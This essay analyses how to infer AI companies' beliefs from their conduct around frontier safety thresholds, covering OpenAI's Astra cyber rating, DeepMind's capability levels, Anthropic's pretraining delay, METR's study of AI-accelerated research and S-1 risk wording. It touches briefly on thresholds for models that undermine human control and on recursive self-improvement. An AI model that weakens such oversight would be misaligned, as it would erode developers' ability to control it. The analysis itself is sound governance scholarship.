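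OpenAI reused the wording almost unchanged for GPT-5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, still describes OpenAI as "treating" its new models as High in biology and cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's statement about Astra described one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at the High" threshold for cybersecurity, which sounds like a finding. Either OpenAI had become more confident, or it uses the two phrases almost interchangeably.

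Google DeepMind made a similar classification in August 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had set off an alert for the ability to help people with little money or equipment cause mass casualties. The company's verdict was "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached", where CCL stands for Critical Capability Level, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Its security already met its standard for models at that level, so Google would have done nothing different about security if it had believed the model had reached it.

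Deep Think also set off the cybersecurity alert, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but here Google DeepMind gave a definite answer of "CCL not reached". On one set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 13 of medium difficulty but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. ConductAtlas quotes a similar finding from the model card for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached the cyber alert but not the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards to that model. Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard approach to development includes adding safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Safeguards that a company adds routinely are weak evidence of what it believes about a particular model.

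In April 2026 Google added another set of levels to its framework, including one for models for which human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this wording as vague, because it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The wording also means that Google couldn't treat a model as over the threshold as a precaution while reserving judgement on whether it was, because a model reaches the level by definition if Google can't rule out that it significantly undermines human control.

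On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had a definite answer by 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and wrote in the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold". Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so.

The protections that OpenAI listed in September, including isolation, encryption and constant monitoring, were much like those it had announced in August. The most visible change was in access to Astra. OpenAI paused some of its own work with the model in August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, but released it to the public in September, after concluding that it was. OpenAI probably did so because its safeguards were now ready, though someone who looked only at how freely it let people use Astra might have guessed that it had become less worried about what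 the model could do.

Apart from the September verdict on Astra, the companies in these cases tended to hedge when a model might have crossed a threshold and to say so plainly when it hadn't. OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 as High in two categories, but wrote of the third that "None of them reach our High threshold". A respectable reason for this is that a company ought to be sure before it says no, because saying no lets it skip safeguards, but it can add safeguards without being sure. A less respectable reason is that companies don't like to announce that their products can help make a weapon.

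### Acting on a claim you doubt

A simple rule explains why a careful company would add safeguards for a threshold it doubts its model has crossed. It should protect the model when

credence × harm > cost,

where the credence is how probable it thinks a crossing is, the harm is the expected damage if the model has crossed and has no extra protection, and the cost is the price of the protection.

Suppose the credence is 0.2, the harm is 100 and the cost is 5, with harm and cost in the same units. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20, four times the cost. The company should therefore act as if the model had crossed the threshold, even though it believes the model probably hasn't.

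With these numbers the break-even credence is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. A company should therefore protect its model at any credence above 5%, even though it wouldn't think a crossing more likely than not until its credence passed 50%. Classifications made between 5% and 50% are precautionary. Mowshowitz's view that a 10% chance of crossing should be enough also fits the rule if the safeguards cost less than a tenth of the harm.

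The rule assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half of the harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 and the break-even credence rises to 0.1. The company should still protect the model, but the margin is smaller.

Outsiders can't infer much about a company's credence from its safeguards. Under the rule, a company with a credence of 0.06 would add the same protection as one with a credence of 0.99. Outsiders also don't know how bad the company thinks the harm would be. If it put the harm at 10 instead of 100, it would protect the model only at a credence above 0.5, so the same safeguards can reflect either a strong belief that the model is moderately dangerous or a weak suspicion that it is extremely dangerous.

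A company that put the harm from a crossing at 100 would have to pay more than 50 for protection to show that it thought a crossing more likely than not. Cheap precautions can't show this, however sincerely the company adopts them.

### What a six-week delay reveals

In November 2026 Anthropic took more expensive steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for AI legislation and said that Anthropic had taken these steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He was inviting readers to judge the company's beliefs by its conduct.

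Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

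Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that, in a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The company was delaying one training run while continuing its other research.

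Anthropic made a promise that sounds less demanding but may matter more. It said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI automates research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate that it made him nearly speechless.

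A company could believe that the danger was close and still have good reason not to do more, so the estimate of two or three days isn't a good measure of what Anthropic believed. Suppose a delay loses the company 5 units of value and prevents 4% of a 100-unit harm. Even if the company were certain of the danger, it would gain only 4 units, so no degree of belief could justify the delay. Anyone who thinks the delay achieves so little against the danger has to look for another purpose. Amodei stated one, which is that better security reduces the risk that someone steals the model, whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later.

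The effect Anthropic expected the delay to have is also better evidence of what it believes than the effect the delay will actually have, since someone who takes a useless medicine may still be quite sure that they are ill.

The delay fits a belief that Anthropic's *next* model would be dangerous, which is close to what the company had told investors on 10 November. Anthropic could have believed that without believing that any existing model had crossed a threshold. The automated-research threshold didn't generally require a delay, so this delay is better evidence of real concern than a required one would have been.

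A cynic could say that Anthropic wanted good publicity while it was preparing to sell shares and lobbying for legislation. Six weeks and 100 researchers would be a lot to commit for publicity, but it's possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. Given that record, one act that hurts the company in the near term doesn't establish much about its motives.

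Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about this kind of act in September, after Anthropic had earlier changed its pace temporarily. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler was worried about safety, but predictable pacing would also make it easier to tell what companies believe. If a company has said in advance what it will do at each level of danger, outsiders can compare its conduct with the rule. With a one-off delay, they can only guess what would have led to a longer one.

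Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If Anthropic stopped, that would be strong evidence that its belief had changed. Carrying on is weaker evidence that its belief is the same, because Anthropic would also carry on if it had changed its mind and broken the promise.

### Moving the line

A company can also respond to a threshold by rewriting it. Anthropic replaced its whole policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In April, Anthropic reworded the automated-research threshold, calling the new wording a "clearer definition" and saying that it did not significantly change the substance.

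Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic listed two thresholds it had updated since its previous report, for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new research wording harder to understand but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and not on other ways it might help someone make a new weapon.

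The timing looks suspicious, especially since METR later found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the automated-research threshold. Perhaps people at Anthropic thought a model was about to cross the old threshold and changed it. But they may have looked closely at the old wording for the first time because they needed to apply it, and found that it didn't describe what they were afraid of. In either case, the company thought the question would soon matter, but it expected an unwelcome answer only in the first.

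Whenever Anthropic changes a threshold, it could make it easier to tell which explanation is right by publishing two verdicts, one under the old wording and one under the new. If both were "not crossed", the change would look harmless. If they differed, readers could judge which wording was the better guide to the danger.

Mowshowitz thinks that the leading companies follow the spirit of their thresholds rather than the letter. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model technically falls short but obviously poses the kind of risk the threshold was meant to catch, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He approves of the caution in the second case but not the leniency in the first. The original idea was that companies would agree in advance to take certain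 actions if certain things happened, and he thinks they should honour this even when a particular crossing seems not to count.

The evidence is better for the cautious half of his claim. Companies gave Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think extra protection before anyone had found that they were over a threshold. The rewordings come closest to illustrating the lenient half, but they have innocent explanations.

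If Mowshowitz is right, it is harder to tell from a company's actions whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. Its actions would depend on whether it thinks the model is dangerous, and it may think a model is dangerous but below the threshold, or harmless but above it. People most want to know whether the company believes a model has crossed in exactly these cases.

### One act, several beliefs

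Interpretationism holds that a company believes whatever best explains its conduct. Critics object that the same act nearly always fits several beliefs. Anthropic might have protected Opus 4 only to get practice, even if it had been confident that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. If several explanations are equally good, nothing seems to settle what the company believes.

Interpretationists reply that a pattern of conduct can rule out explanations that a single act leaves open. Suppose a company believes its model has crossed a threshold, is unsure and careful, or believes the model hasn't crossed it but wants good publicity. The table gives invented probabilities of certain behaviors in each case.

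| What the company does | Believes "crossed" | Unsure and careful | Believes "not crossed", wants publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds safeguards | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Keeps paying for tests to settle the question | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Protects an internal model that outsiders don't know about | 70% | 70% | 10% |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, the safeguards alone shift their probabilities only to about 41%, 36% and 23%. Suppose the company does all three things, and each is independent of the others once we know what the company believes. We can then multiply down the columns to get 0.126, 0.504 and 0.015. Dividing each by their total gives a probability of about 78% that the company is unsure and careful, 20% that it believes "crossed", and 2% for the publicity explanation.

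What Anthropic did with Opus 4 fits the middle column quite well. It kept testing whether the model had crossed the threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already made up its mind. It also left Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time and which had improved less on the weapons tests, under the older, weaker protections. The possible harm was the same for both models, so the natural explanation is that Anthropic thought Sonnet 4 was less likely to have crossed. Another possible explanation is that the protections sometimes block harmless requests, and could have blocked more of them on a model with more users.

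The hardest problem for this reply is that companies know outsiders are watching. Lackey points out that good liars behave just like believers, and a patient enough company could keep that up across a whole pattern of conduct as well as in a single act. The most informative acts are therefore the ones the company doesn't publicize, which the public rarely learns about. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have roughly the same access as an employee. They may be able to see whether the company is as careful in private as it is in public.

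Sometimes even the full pattern won't settle whether a company believes its model has crossed the threshold. An interpretationist can then ascribe a weaker belief. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A company can believe that it *could* be close while thinking it probably isn't. Precautions are good evidence for this kind of belief, because a company that was sure it had nothing to worry about would have little reason to take them.

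## Why did Anthropic's verdict on AI-accelerated research change in 2026?

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic told the public that it had not met its automated-research threshold, because AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Eighty-eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold. Most of the change in its verdict came from answering a different question. Research may also have sped up in between, but the estimates hardly moved.

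### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. The 186-page August Risk Report, which covered the models Anthropic had by 15 July, addressed how large the speedup was. It also covered Model 2, an internal model stronger than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

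One way to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all the company's researchers. Anthropic tested for this with CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz found 62.8% remarkably high but agreed that Model 2 couldn't do the researchers' jobs.

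The other way is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's leading indicators, early signs of a change that will show up later in finished models, pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it believed its models had since become "a key factor in the faster trends", as Zinner reports. It rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this view than before, because its models now did too well on the best task-based tests for the results to be very informative.

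Anthropic's worst case is AI research that speeds itself up and brings an effective scale-up of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, that is roughly three to ten normal years of progress in one. Doubling the pace would bring only two, and Anthropic treats a doubling as "a potential early warning". One could therefore think that Anthropic had met the threshold and that the danger was still low. METR came close to this position when it agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

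### What the public version left out

METR had read a fuller, private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

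The public sentence probably wasn't a lie, since lying requires believing that the statement is false. If Anthropic thought the 1.97 figure was too high, lowered it to 1.8 and allowed for a standard error of 0.3, it would have put the chance of a factor above two at about 25%. It could then honestly have written both "not yet by a factor of 2", as its best guess, and "plausible". METR also found that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

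It was a poor summary, though, because speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.97 are both less than two. Similarly, if a patient's blood pressure is 1.5% below the level at which doctors prescribe a drug, the most useful thing a doctor can report is how close it is to that level.

Anthropic seems to have been unsure in August, and to have published a sentence that made it sound surer than it was. It edits its public reports partly to keep information from competitors, but it is hard to see how the words "roughly two" would have helped one. When METR published the 1.97 in November, Anthropic had the right to redact it and didn't. The figure may have been more sensitive in August, when it was only a month old.

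### METR's eleven weeks

On 12 August, two days before the report came out, METR began a much larger study at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff until 29 October and involved about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

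METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

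| What METR looked at | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR) |
| Staff's impression of their own speed with the best internal model | about 12 times |

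The 95% interval allows only for errors in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

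Anthropic's April estimate of how much its own trend had sped up by the time of Mythos Preview also depended on the starting point. The new pace was 1.86 times the old one if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but more than four times if it began with Opus 4.6. METR noted that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look too large. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

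*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what did. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025.

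The figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

Even if METR's estimate of "about twice" is right, Anthropic may not have seen the doubling its policy requires, because the policy also compares the current pace with what it would be without AI's help. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. With AI's share fixed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, near the top of METR's interval, to be double the pace without AI. This calculation is rough because the 80% is a guess.

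Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work. She read the same report and Anthropic's policy, and thought it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She could be right despite the calculation above, because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

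Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but raised the same concern about rivals and argued that the information was commercially sensitive.

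This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. The threshold exists to warn of AI progress that is too fast to handle, and publishing ways to speed up that progress would work against its purpose. But METR didn't endorse the argument, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even full disclosure might not have ended the disagreement, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

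### Three versions of one warning

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, which includes a list of risks to the business. Anthropic filed the first version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, marked it as incomplete and open to change, and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Zinner compared the first three versions and found revealing changes in a few sentences about AI-accelerated research.

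In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after it had happened. Companies list many risks in such filings, so an investor could easily have overlooked this one.

A week later, Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, so what it had warned might happen had already happened at least once. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, pointed out the new safety text in an amendment mostly about third-quarter finances.

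In the same amendment, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but also that "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the same thing.

By the time Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November, it had determined that the threshold was met. In the filing, the company kept its admission that it had missed an acceleration before, and added that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications".

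It also dropped the reassurance about current models, which is odd because, as far as outsiders can tell, the reassurance was still true. The determination rested on future models, and a day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Perhaps Anthropic thought the reassurance would appear to contradict the determination.

Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days, and METR published its assessment during that time. The timing is weak evidence that the assessment caused the change, because people at Anthropic probably knew its main conclusion by the time of the 2 November amendment, or soon after. METR's access had ended on 29 October, and Anthropic had the right to redact the text before publication. METR was also working from Anthropic's own data.

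The measured pace had not clearly crossed the line either. The private August figures implied 1.97 on one indicator, and METR's main analysis of AECI in the autumn gave 1.9. These measure different things, so they don't show that progress slowed, but 1.9 was not dramatic new evidence for a company that already had 1.97. The newer models did give Anthropic more reason to expect the faster trend to last, which matters a great deal for a forecast. That fits Anthropic's stated reason, which was what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

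Anthropic had other reasons to choose its words carefully. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core business plan in the October filing as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI. Some investors would take a crossed threshold as a sign that the plan was working. The company also had legal reasons to disclose the risk. None of this makes the determination insincere, but the filing was written to help sell shares, which is a reason for caution in reading it as a record of what Anthropic believed.

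### One model and a trend

Suppose a company releases three models, six months apart, that score 100, 110 and 130 on some index. The pace of improvement has doubled, from 10 points per release to 20. That doubling is a property of the series, not of the third model, so someone who tested only the third model couldn't detect it.

Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent because they were about different things. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and that this particular model had not met the threshold. In the filing, it judged where its research was heading.

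Anthropic also probably didn't change its mind overnight. A company doesn't normally decide something like this and put it in a securities filing within a day. Anthropic had already written in the system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". The people responsible for the two documents probably knew on 9 November roughly what the filing would contain the next day.

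The system card could still mislead someone who read nothing else. A customer who saw that the new model had not met the threshold might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not met it either. That would be right for most thresholds, which a company meets only if one of its models does. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is an exception, but people easily go back to talking about models, as METR did when it referred to July models that "had crossed".

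### What it means to expect a doubling

Anthropic had a good reason to let an expectation count towards its verdict. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which show a change only after it has happened. By the time a benchmark trend bends upwards, researchers have already trained the models responsible and may have used them to build the next ones. If a company waited for proof, it might not learn that its pace of research had doubled until months later.

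A single model's AECI score can also hide the change. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the existing models on AECI, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work without trying to give it broad general skills. If so, AECI understated the model's usefulness for research, which is what an early warning about research needs to detect.

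But once an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, the company's belief is a forecast, and the verdict can depend on what "expect" means. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's pace will be 3 times the baseline and a 60% chance that it will be 1.5 times. The average is 2.1 times, so Anthropic expects more than a doubling in the statistical sense, even though it thinks a doubling probably won't happen. Now suppose it sees a 55% chance of exactly 2 times the baseline and a 45% chance of 1.2 times. A doubling is then more likely than not, but the average is only 1.64 times. Only the first forecast meets the threshold if "expect" refers to the average, and only the second does if it means "consider more likely than not".

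The word also sets no time limit. Many people at AI companies have expected for years that AI would someday speed up AI research enormously. If any expectation counted, however distant, Anthropic might have met the threshold the day it adopted it. There must be some limit on how far ahead to look, but Anthropic didn't state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

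This makes the wording of 2 November rather puzzling. If expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, then saying that you "may imminently meet" it roughly means that you may soon expect a doubling. But people who think they will soon have good reason to expect something should mostly expect it already.

If Anthropic thought on 2 November that the next week's data were equally likely to raise its credence in a doubling to 80% or lower it to 30%, its credence that day should have been the average, 55%. It would then already have thought a doubling more likely than not. Its credence could have been below 50% only if it thought the data were more likely to lower it than to raise it. For example, with a 30% chance of rising to 80% and a 70% chance of falling to 20%, its credence would have been 38%.

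Perhaps that was its position. Or perhaps the people in charge already expected a doubling on 2 November and hadn't yet made it official.

Anthropic's forecasts are secret, so outsiders can't check them. They could at least debate an observed doubling using public benchmark scores. METR saw the forecasts but said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows.

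A gentler solution would be for Anthropic to give METR its dated forecasts to publish once the models are out. By then the forecasts would be much less useful to competitors, and readers could see what Anthropic had expected and how accurate it had been. A wrong forecast wouldn't show that Anthropic had been insincere, but the determination would be hard to defend if the sealed forecast had never pointed to a doubling.

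### Who believed what, and when

On the summative account, whether a company believes something depends on how many of the relevant people believe it. Most of the relevant researchers leaned towards "not crossed" for August, which is some evidence of what the company believed then. But leaning is weaker than believing, and the researchers gave METR that opinion afterwards, possibly using data that nobody had in August.

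Nobody has published a count for November of how many researchers expected a doubling. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, but the threshold requires only that AI's role be plausibly substantial. People could disagree about whether AI caused 40% or 80% of the speed-up and still agree on that.

It would matter more on Lackey's account, which also requires the members' reasons to fit together. If half of the people in charge expected a doubling mainly because of AI and the other half mainly because of new hires, she might say the company had no belief about the doubling.

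If only the two officers count, the one clue is what McCandlish wrote after METR published its assessment. He said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. You would expect that from someone who thought Anthropic was near the threshold, but it doesn't show which side he thought the company was on a few days later.

The joint acceptance account gives the neatest history. Anthropic believed "not yet" in August because its officers had approved that position for the company. The private remark that a factor above two was plausible doesn't change this, because a group can adopt a view while admitting it may be wrong. In the October filing, Anthropic took the position that it might notice an acceleration too late. Its view was "not yet, but perhaps very soon" on 2 November, "not this model" on 9 November, and "yes,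 by expectation" on 10 November. From then on, an employee who told a customer that Anthropic had not met the threshold would have had to add that this was a personal opinion.

Tuomela's account fits neatly only if it is clear who accepted the conclusion for the company. According to the filing, "we" made the determination, but Anthropic has not explained whether "we" means the two officers, the board or somebody else. A follower of Tuomela therefore can't check whether the right people, acting in the right roles, committed the company.

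The word "expect" raises a different difficulty for anyone who thinks companies can accept claims but not believe them, because it seems impossible to decide to expect something. But when a company says it expects revenue of $10 billion next year, it means that someone has made a forecast and managers have adopted it for planning. If Anthropic's policy uses "expect" in that sense, a company without beliefs could still meet the threshold.

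A functionalist would look for the state that guided Anthropic's actions, and might date it differently from anyone else. In August, Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its data, which suggests it considered the question open. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications", so the official verdict had not yet changed much of what it did. The delay to pretraining came twenty days later.

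The forecasts may be the best evidence of what Anthropic believed. METR had seen them by 29 October, so Anthropic must have made them before it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. If by then they implied a doubling and Anthropic was planning its research and computing around them, a functionalist would say that it believed in the doubling at least twelve days before it announced that it did.

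## When a chief executive says it, does the company believe it?

Companies keep their internal forecasts secret, but the people who run them regularly give interviews, write essays and speak at conferences. Reporters often attribute these leaders' statements to the company, writing "Google believes" or "OpenAI expects". Whether that is fair depends on what the speaker was doing.

Suppose a chief executive says, "Our model has crossed the threshold." If she says it to a friend over dinner, she is probably giving her own opinion. If she says it to a reporter the day after a committee reached that verdict, she is reporting the company's view. If she says it while signing the determination, she is committing the company to it. And if a contract provides that a partner's licence ends once she declares a crossing, her statement ends the licence.

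### What gives a speaker the authority

A chief executive's personal opinion is better informed than most. But on a summative account, it counts towards what the company believes only if she is one of its operative members, and even then it is one belief among several.

Anyone who knows the company's view can report it accurately, including an engineer who leaks a committee's minutes. Speaking *for* the company also requires a role that others accept. According to the philosopher Kirk Ludwig in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), a spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement because the people involved, including the audience, accept a rule that gives her that role. She needn't believe the announcement or have taken part in the decision behind it. So the spokesperson who denied in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team was speaking for OpenAI, whatever he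 or she privately thought.

Ludwig's account explains how a company can *say* something, which is less than believing it. Lackey's tobacco company had perfectly well-authorised advertisements.

A spokesperson's role also has limits. A press officer with permission to read out a verdict may not add a forecast of her own. A chief executive's limits are much vaguer, and outsiders can rarely tell when she has exceeded them. If she exceeds them and nobody corrects her, employees and customers will start to rely on what she said, and the company's silence will eventually look like agreement.

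A company's own rules determine who has the authority to commit it to a view. At OpenAI the chief executive has that authority, but at Anthropic Amodei shares it with another officer, so he couldn't approve a Risk Report by himself on a podcast. People who have the authority don't use it every time they speak, just as a manager who can sign contracts doesn't sign one every time he mentions a price.

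John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) uses "declaration" to mean an utterance that makes what it says true. For example, a chair can end a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. This works only inside an institution whose rules give the speaker that power, so a passer-by could not end the meeting by saying the same words.

Some declarations are also supposed to be true. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out is judging whether the ball got there first, but the runner counts as out even if the umpire is wrong. Searle noted that an umpire or a judge can therefore lie while making a declaration, whereas someone who nominates a candidate can't. A threshold determination is like the umpire's call. It should follow the evidence, and it also changes which rules apply.

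### "No significant end-to-end acceleration" and "a major factor"

In recent statements, Google DeepMind and its chief executive appear to disagree about the company's progress. In October 2026 the company published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, a 217-page report on one of its newest models. One heading in the report is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The next finding is that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

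On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as "a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities" and credited it with the faster launch schedule. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors, which then help to build theirs.

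Kavukcuoglu may not have used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in his Financial Times interview. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the newspaper never quotes him using it and gives no figure for how much the self-improvement helped. Faisal also mentions a fact-check of eight viral claims about the interview, which found that the newspaper's text supported only three.

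A lot also depends on the words "end-to-end", because AI can make one part of the work far faster without making the whole much faster. Faisal reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, but that this cut total training time by only about 1%. If 23% faster means that the part does 1.23 times as much work per hour, it needs about 19% less time. A 1% overall saving then implies that the part originally took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

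The lab's figures on code show a similar gap. The News International reports that AI was heavily involved in about 44% of code changes in April and 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

AI can be a major cause of progress even when progress doesn't speed up. Suppose a lab used to make 10 units of progress a year. The easy ideas run out, so its researchers alone would now make only 7, and AI adds 3. AI is then responsible for 30% of the progress, which is surely a major factor, but the lab still makes 10 units a year. Anthropic decided in July that a case like this would not meet its automated-research threshold.

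More frequent launches don't require faster research either. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from 13 October to 18 November, but they are variants of one generation that balance speed and depth differently.

Ten days before the interview appeared, Kavukcuoglu was more specific on the lab's podcast. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that he said AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, but that the lab was still far from a complete loop of self-improvement. That fits the October finding about partial automation well. Google hasn't disclosed how much of the computing power the agents control.

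Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the lab credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. It would be odd to give that explanation in October and then give recursive self-improvement a major role in November, if both explanations were about Argon. Kavukcuoglu may have meant the later models, or the lab's view may have changed in between.

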